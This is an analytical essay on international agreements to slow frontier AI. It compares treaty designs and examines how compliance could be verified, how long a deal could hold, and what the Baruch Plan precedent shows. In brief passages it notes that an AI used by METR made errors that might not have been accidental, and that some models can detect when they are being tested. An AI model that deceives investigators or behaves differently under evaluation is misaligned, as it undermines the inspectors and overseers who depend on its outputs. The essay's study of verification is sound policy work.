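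A hardwired pause would end more slowly than the others, because factories would have to start making training chips again. That would give the world some warning and reduce the sudden jump in capability that can follow a pause. But it would also leave an honest country with few training chips to respond if it caught its rival cheating. The MIRI treaty would let countries keep their chips, so either side could restart quickly. Scher and colleagues considered scrapping existing chips and the supply chain that makes them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it to preserve the safe use of existing models.

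How long a slowdown should last depends mostly on how difficult alignment is. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Scher and colleagues think five years might not be enough and want governments to prepare for a halt that could last decades. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the AI Futures Project also expects to need many years, so it wants an immediate pause in AI research followed by negotiations on either Plan A or the MIRI treaty.

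The three designs compare as follows:

| Design | What it restricts | What it allows | What it requires | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | Training above 10^24 FLOP; unmonitored clusters of more than 16 H100s; research leading towards superintelligence | Existing models; narrow AI; training below 10^22 FLOP without approval, and up to 10^24 FLOP with it | US and Chinese leadership, nearly global membership, a search for existing chips, and monitoring of chips and researchers | When agreed safety conditions are met, possibly after decades |
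| Hardwired pause | Production of chips that can train frontier models; training on old chips | Inference on approved models; declared research in scientific preserves | US and Chinese consent, new chip designs, a register of old chips and monitoring of chip factories | After about ten years, depending on algorithms |
| IFP's pacing | Automated AI research that passes a danger threshold | Everything below the threshold; wider use of existing AI; safety research | Agreed thresholds, access to company data and incentives to move chips and staff | No fixed date; work can resume as safety research makes it less risky |

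## Could each side check that the other was complying?

All of these designs depend on each government being able to catch the other cheating, which depends mostly on the scale of the cheating. With access to each other's chip factories, data centers and laboratories, the United States and China could probably detect a secret training run as large as those behind today's best models. They could easily miss a run at the limit set in MIRI's draft treaty, and secret research on algorithms would be even harder to find.

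### What each side would need to know

Inspectors have to find out how many AI chips exist, where they are and what they are computing. If the agreement also restricts research, they need to know what researchers, and increasingly AI models, are working on.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out four checks on a country's chips. Each country would declare its large groups of chips and what it uses them for. Inspectors would then check that the declared work took place as described, that it obeyed the rules, that the same chips did no other large-scale work, and that the country had no hidden chips.

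A government that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check, so perfect monitoring of declared data centers achieves little if the government can build another in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026) compared eight sets of proposals and found that the proposals focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

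### Counting the chips

New chips are fairly easy to count because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory, follow it through testing and packaging, and confirm that it reached a declared data center. They would need permission from Beijing to do this in Chinese factories, and from Washington and Taipei to do it elsewhere.

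Existing chips are a bigger problem. Companies have bought about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to the Epoch AI count that Koopmanschap and Barten use. Epoch has traced 15.7 million to specific owners and another 1.1 million to China in general. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work on sales records could identify the owners of most of these, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Even when the owner is known, the location may not be. Epoch has found the data centers that hold just 15 percent of all the chips, although it looked only for the largest data centers.

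Even an inventory that was 99 percent complete would miss about 200,000 chips. If these were as fast as Nvidia's H100, they could perform 10^27 FLOP in under five months, though their owner would still have to find somewhere to run them unnoticed.

A chip could also help confirm its location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. In November 2024, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI estimated in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a version secure enough to trust was at least two years away. In August 2026, IFP still considered none of the main verification technologies mature.

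Congress may require a simpler version sooner. A House committee has approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking on exported advanced chips, and the Senate's annual defense bill includes a similar measure, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. But the requirement would cover only exports, so it would help Washington track chips abroad and give Beijing no information about chips in the United States.

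### Looking from outside

Large data centers are hard to hide because their chips produce so much heat. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how analysts can estimate a site's capacity from building permits, hardware specifications and the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10,000 H100 chips, which use about 10 megawatts (MW). In one test, an automated classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW and missed all four below it.

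Sites quickly become harder to detect as they get smaller. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, and few buildings of that size have the large cooling towers or chillers that the chips require. A thousand H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred fit in a 12-meter container and use about as much electricity as a medium-sized business, of which there are millions.

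These estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government would struggle to hide 100,000 H100s, but they can't rule it out. On the other hand, their figure of 10,000 is based on one public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that it may miss many data centers below 100 MW. Several of these smaller sites can add up to a large one. Epoch AI also acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a building may not show who is using it. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods, partly because a government could build underground or underwater. But that would require specialist contractors, who might reveal the site.

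Newer chips will make the search harder because they do more computing with the same power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google data center has the capacity of 199,000 H100s and uses 237 MW. Epoch projects that by late 2028 it will have the capacity of 904,000 H100s and use 395 MW. At that efficiency, a site just below 10 MW could match nearly 23,000 H100s.

### How the limit decides what can be hidden

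A chip running at 40 percent of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second performs about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day. It would need about 29,000 days to reach a limit of 10^24 FLOP, so 290 such chips could reach it in 100 days. The table repeats the calculation for higher limits, assuming each chip needs about a kilowatt. The last column shows how long a hidden site with 10,000 chips, roughly the most that might escape detection by satellite without special concealment, would take to reach each limit.

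| Training limit | Chips needed for a 100-day run | Power needed | Time with 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.3 MW | 3 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 3 MW | 29 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 29 MW | 290 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 290 MW | 8 years |

Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set a firm limit on training compute. MIRI's is 10^24 FLOP, another is 10^25, and the other two are 10^27. A government would have to hide about 80,000 chips to break a limit of 10^27 within a year, but only 80 to break MIRI's.

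A high limit is therefore much easier to enforce, but prevents much less. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would allow training runs larger than any known from 2025. MIRI's lower limit leaves a wider margin of safety, but breaking it would take far less computing power and so be easier to hide.

A government could also divide a large training run among several sites. Thirty sites with 10,000 chips each could perform 10^27 FLOP in about 100 days if they worked together as efficiently as a single site. They would probably lose some efficiency, but a government trying to avoid detection might accept the loss. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for suspicious buildings.

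### Checking what known chips are doing

Inspectors could start visiting declared data centers without any new technology. They would count a random sample of the chips, compare the serial numbers with a registry, and install cameras to make sure nobody moved the chips between visits. Scher and Thiergart thought governments could set up such a registry in less than a year. It would be easier if owners moved their chips to a small number of sites.

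A camera can show that a chip is still in its rack, but not whether it is training a model or running one for customers. To find out, inspectors could use "compute accounting". The owner declares every large job, and inspectors rerun randomly chosen parts of each one on a separate computer that both sides trust to check that the results match. Power meters and other sensors show whether the declared jobs account for all the work the chips did.

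Compute accounting will always have a margin of error. If inspectors could account for 99 percent of the work in a data center with 100,000 chips, the remaining 1 percent would equal the work of 1,000 chips. Those chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in a month but would need about 80 years to perform 10^27. Inspectors could therefore enforce a high compute limit long before their accounting was precise enough to enforce a low one.

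Baker and colleagues combine these methods with others in six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own:

| Layer | What it would do | How ready it was in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Create signed records of the code and data that each chip used | Basic versions exist but are probably insecure; stronger ones may need new chips |
| Network taps | Record data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Simpler versions could fit existing chips; the strongest need redesigned hardware |
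| Sensors outside the chips | Measure power use and other signals to find undeclared work | Could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programs | Let staff report violations safely, perhaps for a reward | Could start soon; effectiveness uncertain |
| Interviews | Question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon; effectiveness uncertain |
| National intelligence | Use spies, intercepted communications and hacking to find violations | Already exists; other countries may be unable to check the findings |

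They think a determined state could probably get around the first three layers until researchers make substantial progress. Features inside the chips could reveal the most, but they also require the most trust. A government would have to believe that the designer and manufacturer had not weakened the chip's security, and the United States and China would be relying on each other's companies. Fixing a hardware flaw might mean replacing millions of chips. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

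Separate monitoring devices avoid some of this, because engineers from both countries could examine a simple design and take random samples apart. But precise monitoring might need a device for every chip, so factories would have to make millions. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a cheaper approach, which is to record the traffic between a whole group of chips and the outside world. The records would give inspectors evidence of how the owner used the chips, but would not help them find undeclared chips.

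By IFP's optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide are working on any of this. IFP wants the US government and industry to build a data center whose work outsiders can fully verify, and to hold a competition in which teams win prizes for breaking mock agreements without getting caught. The competition seems particularly worthwhile, because nobody has yet tested these systems against opponents with the skill and money of a major government.

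All six layers are meant for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Three thousand H100s would take about 100 days to perform 10^25 FLOP, so even a complete system would not necessarily catch a violation of MIRI's lower limit.

### Would somebody talk?

Frontier AI projects have involved hundreds of people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, not counting staff at Microsoft, and Google's paper on its Gemini models lists 1,254. If each person working on a secret project had a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them would report it that year would be 94 percent for a project with 287 people and 18 percent for one with 20.

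These figures assume that people decide independently, but a government would choose loyal staff and watch them closely. Financial rewards could make reports more likely. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an American program that gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties in financial cases and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. It also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

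Interviews are less reliable because nobody has a dependable lie detector. Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing one, because governments could abuse it. But even weak methods can be useful together. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each independently had a 20 percent chance of exposing a secret project, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 49 percent. In the simplest game described earlier, any chance of detection above one third deters cheating.

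In practice, the three methods' chances of detecting a secret project are not independent, because a small project is harder to detect by any of them. Automation will make it easier to keep a project small. A government may soon need far fewer researchers, though it would still need people to build and maintain the data center.

### Must a deal wait for better technology?

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the newsletter amodo, argues that the two countries need verification technology to slow down without naively trusting each other. IFP takes a similar view but allows for an earlier deal. It thinks a reliable agreement today would require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centers. Without better technology, it warns, an attempt at pacing could turn into a pause, because it would be easier to confirm that a data center was off than that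 it was doing only permitted work.

Choussat and Khoja, writing in AI Frontiers, argue that human inspectors would be enough. Under their "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would each work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could enter offices and data centers, question staff, and read internal messages, code, experiment logs and records of chip use, but they could not change anything. Companies already keep most of these records, so governments could start quickly.

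Inspectors with this much access could enforce rules that can't be enforced by measuring power use. They could see which jobs used the most compute and ask whether these were research into stronger models. They could also limit how long AI agents worked without supervision, or check which skills a company was teaching a model in post-training. This is probably the most practical method now available for IFP's version of pacing, which would restrict only dangerous kinds of automated research.

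Inspectors would still have a lot of material to read. Choussat and Khoja suggest that they search it with AI, using either the company's own agents or a system the inspectors trust. METR had to use AI this way when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and it caught the model making errors that METR could not be sure were accidental. Inspectors should therefore avoid relying on the company's own agents, especially if those agents might be breaking the rules.

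The proposal's weakest claim is that inspectors would reveal few trade secrets that foreign governments cannot already steal. Choussat and Khoja argue that staff move between companies, hackers can break into networks, and spies can bribe or threaten employees. AI companies probably are vulnerable to a determined state, but theft is slow and incomplete, and the thief can't easily tell which of the stolen ideas matter. An inspector could read the whole record as it was written and ask the researchers to explain it.

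The harm would also depend on whether the agreement lasted. While both countries kept to it, neither could use the other's secrets to train a much stronger model. If it collapsed, the country that had been behind would restart with most of the leader's knowledge. The United States, which is ahead, would therefore risk more than China, unless Chinese companies were behind mainly because they lacked chips.

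Some secrets are also military. Anthropic reportedly sent engineers to help the National Security Agency use its Mythos model, and Washington would be very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors read their messages. Governments could exempt such work from inspection, but each would then have to trust that the other was not using the exemption to hide forbidden training.

Beijing would also have to accept a large change. Chinese regulators can already examine the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. But Chinese rules do not give any independent evaluator a permanent place inside a laboratory, so Beijing would have to give American inspectors access that it does not yet guarantee even to outsiders it chooses itself.

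Choussat and Khoja argue more convincingly that neither country could easily hide a large project. They would have chipmakers hand over their production and sales records, compare these with the declared chips, and use satellite images and electricity data as a further check. This should work reasonably well for detecting a training run that needs 290,000 chips, but it is much less convincing for one that needs 290. At present, up to a million chips may have no known owner. Inspectors inside OpenAI or DeepSeek would also learn nothing about a secret government laboratory unless staff or chips moved there.

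Their claim that a slowdown is technically possible now therefore holds for high limits on training and for rules about research at known companies, but not for a limit as low as MIRI's. Better technology would help most by making inspections politically acceptable. For example, an AI inspector could search a company's files, report only whether it had found a violation, and then have its memory erased. Both governments would have to trust the inspector, and researchers have not solved that problem either.

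Some Chinese and Western researchers are already working on this together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, which they treat as complementary. They think the methods need more research and testing, and public authorities need to be involved, before the two countries could agree on practical arrangements. A joint paper does not commit either government, but engineers from both countries will have to examine any monitoring device before their governments trust it.

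### Why research is harder to check than hardware

A new training method can fit in a few pages of notes, and testing it may need little equipment. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic advances behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of these advances with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips, or with roughly 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 and can perform 10^21 FLOP in less than four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips this small.

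The MIRI treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring, so someone could break its research rules using chips that it allows.

However, many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, and some of the most important advances show their full benefit only at scale. A secret research group would eventually need more chips to find out which of its ideas were worth using, and this would make it easier to detect. Scher also expects a legal ban to discourage most people. He informally guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, but he calls the figure speculative, and it is a poor guide to what a government might do in secret.

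Automating AI research makes this problem worse, because a secret project would no longer need skilled scientists, who are limited in number and might blow the whistle. Once AI can do the research alone, the project needs only chips and a capable model, which can be copied. Scher considers hidden data centers the hardest problem because they could run both the automated researchers and their experiments. The one advantage is that closely monitoring AI systems would raise fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring scientists.

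Scher lists 28 measures that could help. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most useful against secret projects. At known companies, he prefers automated systems that would review code and look for signs that AI models were doing forbidden research, with people stepping in only when necessary. Many AI companies already scan what their models do for other kinds of misuse, so scanning for AI research too should be fairly easy. Proving to a foreign government that the scan covered every model on every chip would be much harder.

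Governments would also have to define forbidden research precisely enough for inspectors to recognize it, which is hard because researchers often can't predict where an idea will lead. Testing new models for unexplained improvements could reveal that somebody had broken the rules. But inspectors would need access to the models, and some models can detect when they are being tested. A broad definition would catch more violations but give governments more power over legitimate science, and Scher warns that they could use these measures for political repression.

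Monitoring large data centers would still limit the value of a secret discovery. Scher proposes that inspectors review the methods used in every significant training run on monitored chips. A secret group might invent a better algorithm on eight chips, but it could not use the algorithm in a declared data center without revealing it to inspectors. It would have to train the model on hidden chips instead, though it would need fewer of them if its algorithm was better.

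## How long could an agreement hold?

Better algorithms let cheaters use fewer chips, so inspection would get harder each year an agreement lasted. Countries outside it could also keep advancing towards the frontier while its members paused. Members could respond by limiting research, cutting off chip supplies or threatening sabotage, but how long these measures would work depends heavily on how fast AI training becomes more efficient.

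### How better software weakens a compute limit

Suppose a better way to choose training data halves the compute needed to train a model that once took 10^26 FLOP. Anson Ho explains in an Epoch AI newsletter that developers can use such a gain to reach the same level of capability with less compute, or a higher level with the same compute. A fixed limit on compute doesn't prevent them from doing either.

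Ho suspects that most of these gains come from better data rather than better algorithms. Distillation alone, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs, can greatly reduce the compute needed. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. The main slowdown proposals would leave existing models in use, so people could keep training new models on their outputs.

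The older estimate of a threefold gain each year comes from a study of 231 language models, which found that the compute needed for a given result halved every 8.4 months. The margin of error runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to a yearly gain of between sixfold and 1.8-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still uses rates near threefold, partly because the price of getting a fixed score from open-weight models has fallen at about that rate, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

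Ho's own best guess, from February 2026, is tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between twofold and 50-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and also got a median of about tenfold, but its results ranged from twofold to 400-fold and it calls the method unreliable. A treaty drafter would have to plan for the whole range:

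| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until a result that took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^24 | Time until 16 H100 chips could produce it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6.6 years | 9.0 years |
| 3× | 4.2 years | 5.6 years |
| 10× | 2.0 years | 2.7 years |
| 50× | 1.2 years | 1.6 years |

MIRI's draft treaty leaves 16 H100s unmonitored. At Ho's central rate, a company or university could use that many to match one of the largest training runs of 2025 before the end of the treaty's third year.

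*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how governments would have to keep lowering a compute limit as the training runs it allows become more capable. (Peter Barnett works at MIRI and helped write its draft treaty.) If training efficiency triples each year, MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^22 after 4.2 years just to hold capabilities where they were. In the original draft, nobody needs permission below 10^22, so each reduction would bring more ordinary research under control. Efficiency gains also make dangerous training possible on unmonitored chips.

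MIRI's draft would let a technical body change the thresholds at once, for 30 days, unless the Executive Council objected. This would avoid waiting years for a new treaty, but inspectors would still have to enforce the lower limit.

### Would a compute limit also slow the algorithms?

There is some evidence that limiting compute would also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older network design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10^15 FLOP, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Much of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may therefore come from a few old ones whose benefits grow as companies buy more chips. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the apparent gains would have been much smaller if compute had not grown.

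If that is right, a cap on training runs would prevent some of the progress that threatens the cap. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from them to runs 100,000 times as large. Ho also points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data.

A cap on training compute might also change which algorithms researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes an extreme model in which better algorithms help only if training compute keeps growing, so capabilities eventually stagnate under a cap. It adds that researchers facing a long-term limit might instead develop algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Such algorithms would do the most to undermine a compute limit.

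Barnett therefore thinks governments would need some restrictions on research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. The delay would depend on how much research the restrictions stopped. At the threefold rate, the hundredfold fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP would take 4.2 years. Halving the rate of progress would lengthen that to 8.4 years, and cutting it by nine tenths would lengthen it to 42. But cutting the number of researchers by nine tenths might not slow progress that much, because the ones who remain might be the best, and AI could do much of the work of those who left.

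How long an agreement could hold also depends on how capable AI already is when it begins. *AI breakout time*, an online essay, argues that each new model speeds up work on its successor, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous capability takes less time than the fifth before it. If an agreement freezes AI at a higher level, a cheater has less far to go and better tools for getting there. Pacing has the same weakness, because a cheater's starting point keeps rising for as long as the agreement lasts.

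Some failures would be almost impossible to reverse. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and the weights of the largest open models, at about a terabyte, fit on a portable drive. If somebody trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or automate AI research, deleting it would not reassure other governments, because nobody knows how to prove that no copies remain. If the weights became public, Barnett thinks it could be effectively impossible to stop people running them.

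### How close are the followers?

A holdout can keep developing frontier AI without cheating, since it never agreed to slow down. The companies nearest the American frontier are Chinese, and their progress is fairly easy to measure because they release many of their best models as open weights.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a public closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight model. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

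Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average of four months in the first part of 2026. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute put the leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. All these comparisons use public models. American laboratories may have had equally good models privately well before release, so the true lead is probably longer than Raschka's three months.

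The gap in computing power is far wider. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centers, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. The site has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and they expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. China has plenty of electricity for such sites, but American export controls leave Huawei with slower and less efficient chips.

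Both figures can be right because they measure different things. Raschka's shows how soon a follower can repeat what a leader has already done, while data center size is a better indication of who could do something new. A follower can wait for training to require less compute, read published research and train on the leader's outputs. Efficiency alone doesn't fully explain such a short lag, because at a tenfold yearly gain, a developer with 7 percent of the leader's compute would need about 14 months to match a given result.

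Part of the explanation is that Chinese companies also use chips outside China. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented foreign capacity makes up about a fifth of their compute, and about a third of what they could use to train their most advanced models. That third equals roughly 1.2 million H100s. Most of the overseas capacity that analysts can link to Chinese tenants is in three data centers in Johor, Malaysia.

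Copying through distillation probably explains some of the rest. Kimi K3, Moonshot's model from July, came close to the best American models on popular benchmarks but was far behind them in mathematics and in an independent British test of cyber skills. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that this uneven pattern could be a sign of distillation. The evidence is weak, since Moonshot might have put less effort into those skills. Moonshot attributes its progress to a new design that it says gets 2.5 times as much out of each unit of compute. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their gains.

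### What export controls can add

In November, the US Commerce Department moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Suppliers now need a license to send these chips to any foreign data center that gives Chinese companies access to more than a small cluster, equivalent to about 760 H100s. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that the rule followed the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, which had drawn attention to Chinese access through Southeast Asia.

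In ChinaTalk's model, for every 10% of rented compute that the rule stops, the growth of China's frontier compute is delayed by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half would delay it by five or six months. Enforcement is the main uncertainty. The rule exempts chips used only to recommend content, such as videos, and does not yet cover data centers inside the United States. ChinaTalk also expects the gap between models to widen less than the gap in compute. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the lag could reach nine months if the chip rules and new defenses against distillation both work.

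China's own chips are unlikely to close the gap soon. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up with Nvidia. Huawei's main bottleneck is the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

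But the controls also push China to build its own supply chain. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, although its advantage in computing power per unit of memory should grow. A more independent Chinese industry would be harder to restrain from outside. Barnett wants governments to keep chipmaking concentrated because a few factories are much easier to track than many. Export controls support that aim by keeping equipment out of other countries, but they undermine it if China replaces that equipment with its own.

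### What the leader could gain by slowing alone

Suppose Chinese laboratories are three months behind and would continue at their present speed whatever the Americans did. If American companies stopped, China would catch up in three months and then move ahead. If they slowed to half speed, China would take six months to catch up, but the frontier would have advanced in that time by what now takes three months. In both cases, the world then reaches each new level of AI three months later than it otherwise would. The leader can choose how quickly to use up its lead, but it can't delay progress by more than the length of that lead.

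In 2025, Scher and colleagues similarly estimated that an American halt might gain about six months. They expected an agreement between the United States and China without global enforcement to last longer, probably a couple of years, until the next country caught up.

The calculation is too pessimistic if followers depend on the leader. Chinese companies have far less compute, and they might slow down once they reached the frozen frontier and had no stronger model to copy. If they then moved at half their present speed, the frontier would be nine months behind its normal path after 15 months, and the delay would keep growing. *America First*, an online essay, says that only one country can produce a frontier model and asks whether the United States could therefore pace AI alone. Nobody knows how fast Chinese companies would move without an American lead to follow, and the US government could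 find out only by giving up that lead.

That makes a larger lead attractive to people who want to slow down. Amodei writes that pacing in democracies "will be limited by the lead" they have over China, and he wants that lead to be as large as possible. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, reports hearing similar arguments in Washington, but nobody there could say how large a lead would be enough. Qian thinks anxiety about China rests partly on misleading claims about its energy, robots or adoption of AI, so a wider gap on benchmarks might not reduce it. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said Kimi K3's success showed that the United States could not risk slowing AI with excessive regulation.

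### From diplomacy to sanctions and chip denial

Members of an agreement would first try to persuade holdouts to join. The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests offering them access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses, and technical help to poorer countries. Countries that still refused would face sanctions, visa bans and trade restrictions. Members would also forbid their own citizens to fund, teach or carry out banned research anywhere, because a few experienced researchers who moved abroad could make a large difference to a small program.

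Denying chips to holdouts would probably matter more than any of these. If the United States, China and their close allies all took part, no other country could make state-of-the-art AI chips, and the chips holdouts already owned would gradually wear out. The weak point is the stock of chips that already exists when the agreement starts. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might buy chips in advance, and that smuggled chips leave few records for investigators to follow.

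Sanctions can also fail against a determined government. MIRI's team cites North Korea as a precedent for punishing a country that defies such an agreement, but North Korea kept its nuclear weapons.

These tools work less well against the United States and China, which would have to lead the agreement. The United States could cut China off from foreign chips and equipment, though it already withholds the best. China could withhold refined rare earths, which are among the materials that only a few countries supply to chipmakers, according to Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday in Mint. Each could hurt the other, but neither could expect sanctions to stop a project the other considered vital to its security.

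A leading member might also lose interest in the agreement. Barnett expects that countries will give up more by holding back as their economies and armies come to depend on AI, and that AI companies will use their growing wealth to lobby against restraint. MIRI's draft would require a country that withdrew to spend 12 months helping to put its large chip clusters out of use. A superpower that left to race would have little reason to comply, and the remaining members would have to decide whether to use force.

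### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

MIRI's draft allows members to use force against anyone credibly moving towards superintelligence. They could escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks, and then to seizing or disabling hardware. Barnett also thinks military action might be necessary in extreme cases, and cites *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

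Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base their proposal on fear of attack rather than a treaty. Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect a government to attack a rival's project rather than let it win. If every government knows this, none should expect to win by racing. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt training runs, and openly attack data centers if that failed. To make the standoff more stable, they want governments to clarify how they would escalate, build data centers away from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

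This threat would deter a bid for dominance, but it might not slow ordinary progress. Two countries could advance side by side for years, each careful not to get far ahead. The threat has a clearer purpose as a way to enforce an existing agreement, because the parties would already have defined a violation and have inspectors to look for one.

Critics object that carrying out the threat could start the war it is meant to prevent. The country under attack might mistake sabotage of an AI project for the start of a wider assault, especially if its armed forces used the same data centers. It might also retaliate to avoid looking weak. And a government that expected the target to become better protected would have a reason to strike before it was sure an attack was necessary.

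Mistakes are a serious danger even if leaders stay calm. Suppose a rival runs a forbidden project in 5 years out of 100. Intelligence agencies detect a real project 80 percent of the time and raise a false alarm in 5 percent of the other years. Over the century, they would raise about four correct alarms and nearly five false ones. A government that attacked after every alarm would, more often than not, be attacking a country that had kept its word. On-site inspections could remove many false alarms, which is a good reason to use sabotage to supplement verification rather than replace it.

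Barnett argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably also be worried enough to enforce the agreement. That seems plausible when the violator is a small country with a few data centers, but less so when it has nuclear weapons, because leaders would have to weigh an uncertain danger from AI against the much more familiar danger of nuclear war. The decision would be even harder because, as Barnett points out, nobody can identify the moment when a project becomes too dangerous to stop.

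Sabotage also requires finding the target. If a forbidden training run needs 100,000 chips when the agreement begins, it will need only 1,000 after about four years if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, or after two years if it grows tenfold each year. Satellites would probably miss a site that small. The threat of an attack would therefore weaken about as fast as inspections, unless limits on research slowed the gains in efficiency.

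## What do earlier agreements to restrain technologies show?

Governments failed to agree on international control of atomic energy in 1946, but every country eventually joined a 1987 treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals. The agreements that succeeded had advantages such as facilities that were hard to hide or products that were easy to replace, and frontier AI has only some of these.

### The Baruch Plan

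In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up once an international body could stop everyone else from building them. American advisers proposed an Atomic Development Authority with a worldwide monopoly over most of the field, including the materials and facilities needed for a bomb. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* says the American negotiator, Bernard Baruch, added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no country could veto in the UN Security Council.

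Five days after Baruch presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban nuclear weapons first and discuss how to check compliance afterwards. The American order would have left the Soviet Union without a bomb while the United States still had some, and the Soviet order would have disarmed the United States before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union. A UN commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Moscow had a veto in the Security Council and the plan was never adopted.

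Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. In August 1945, Stalin had launched a crash program to build a bomb, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's later view that Stalin would never have given it up. Yet in October 1946, two weeks after a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification, Stalin told an American journalist that "strict international control was necessary". Xi's support for human control of AI may be more sincere, but governments have endorsed control before without meaning to accept it.

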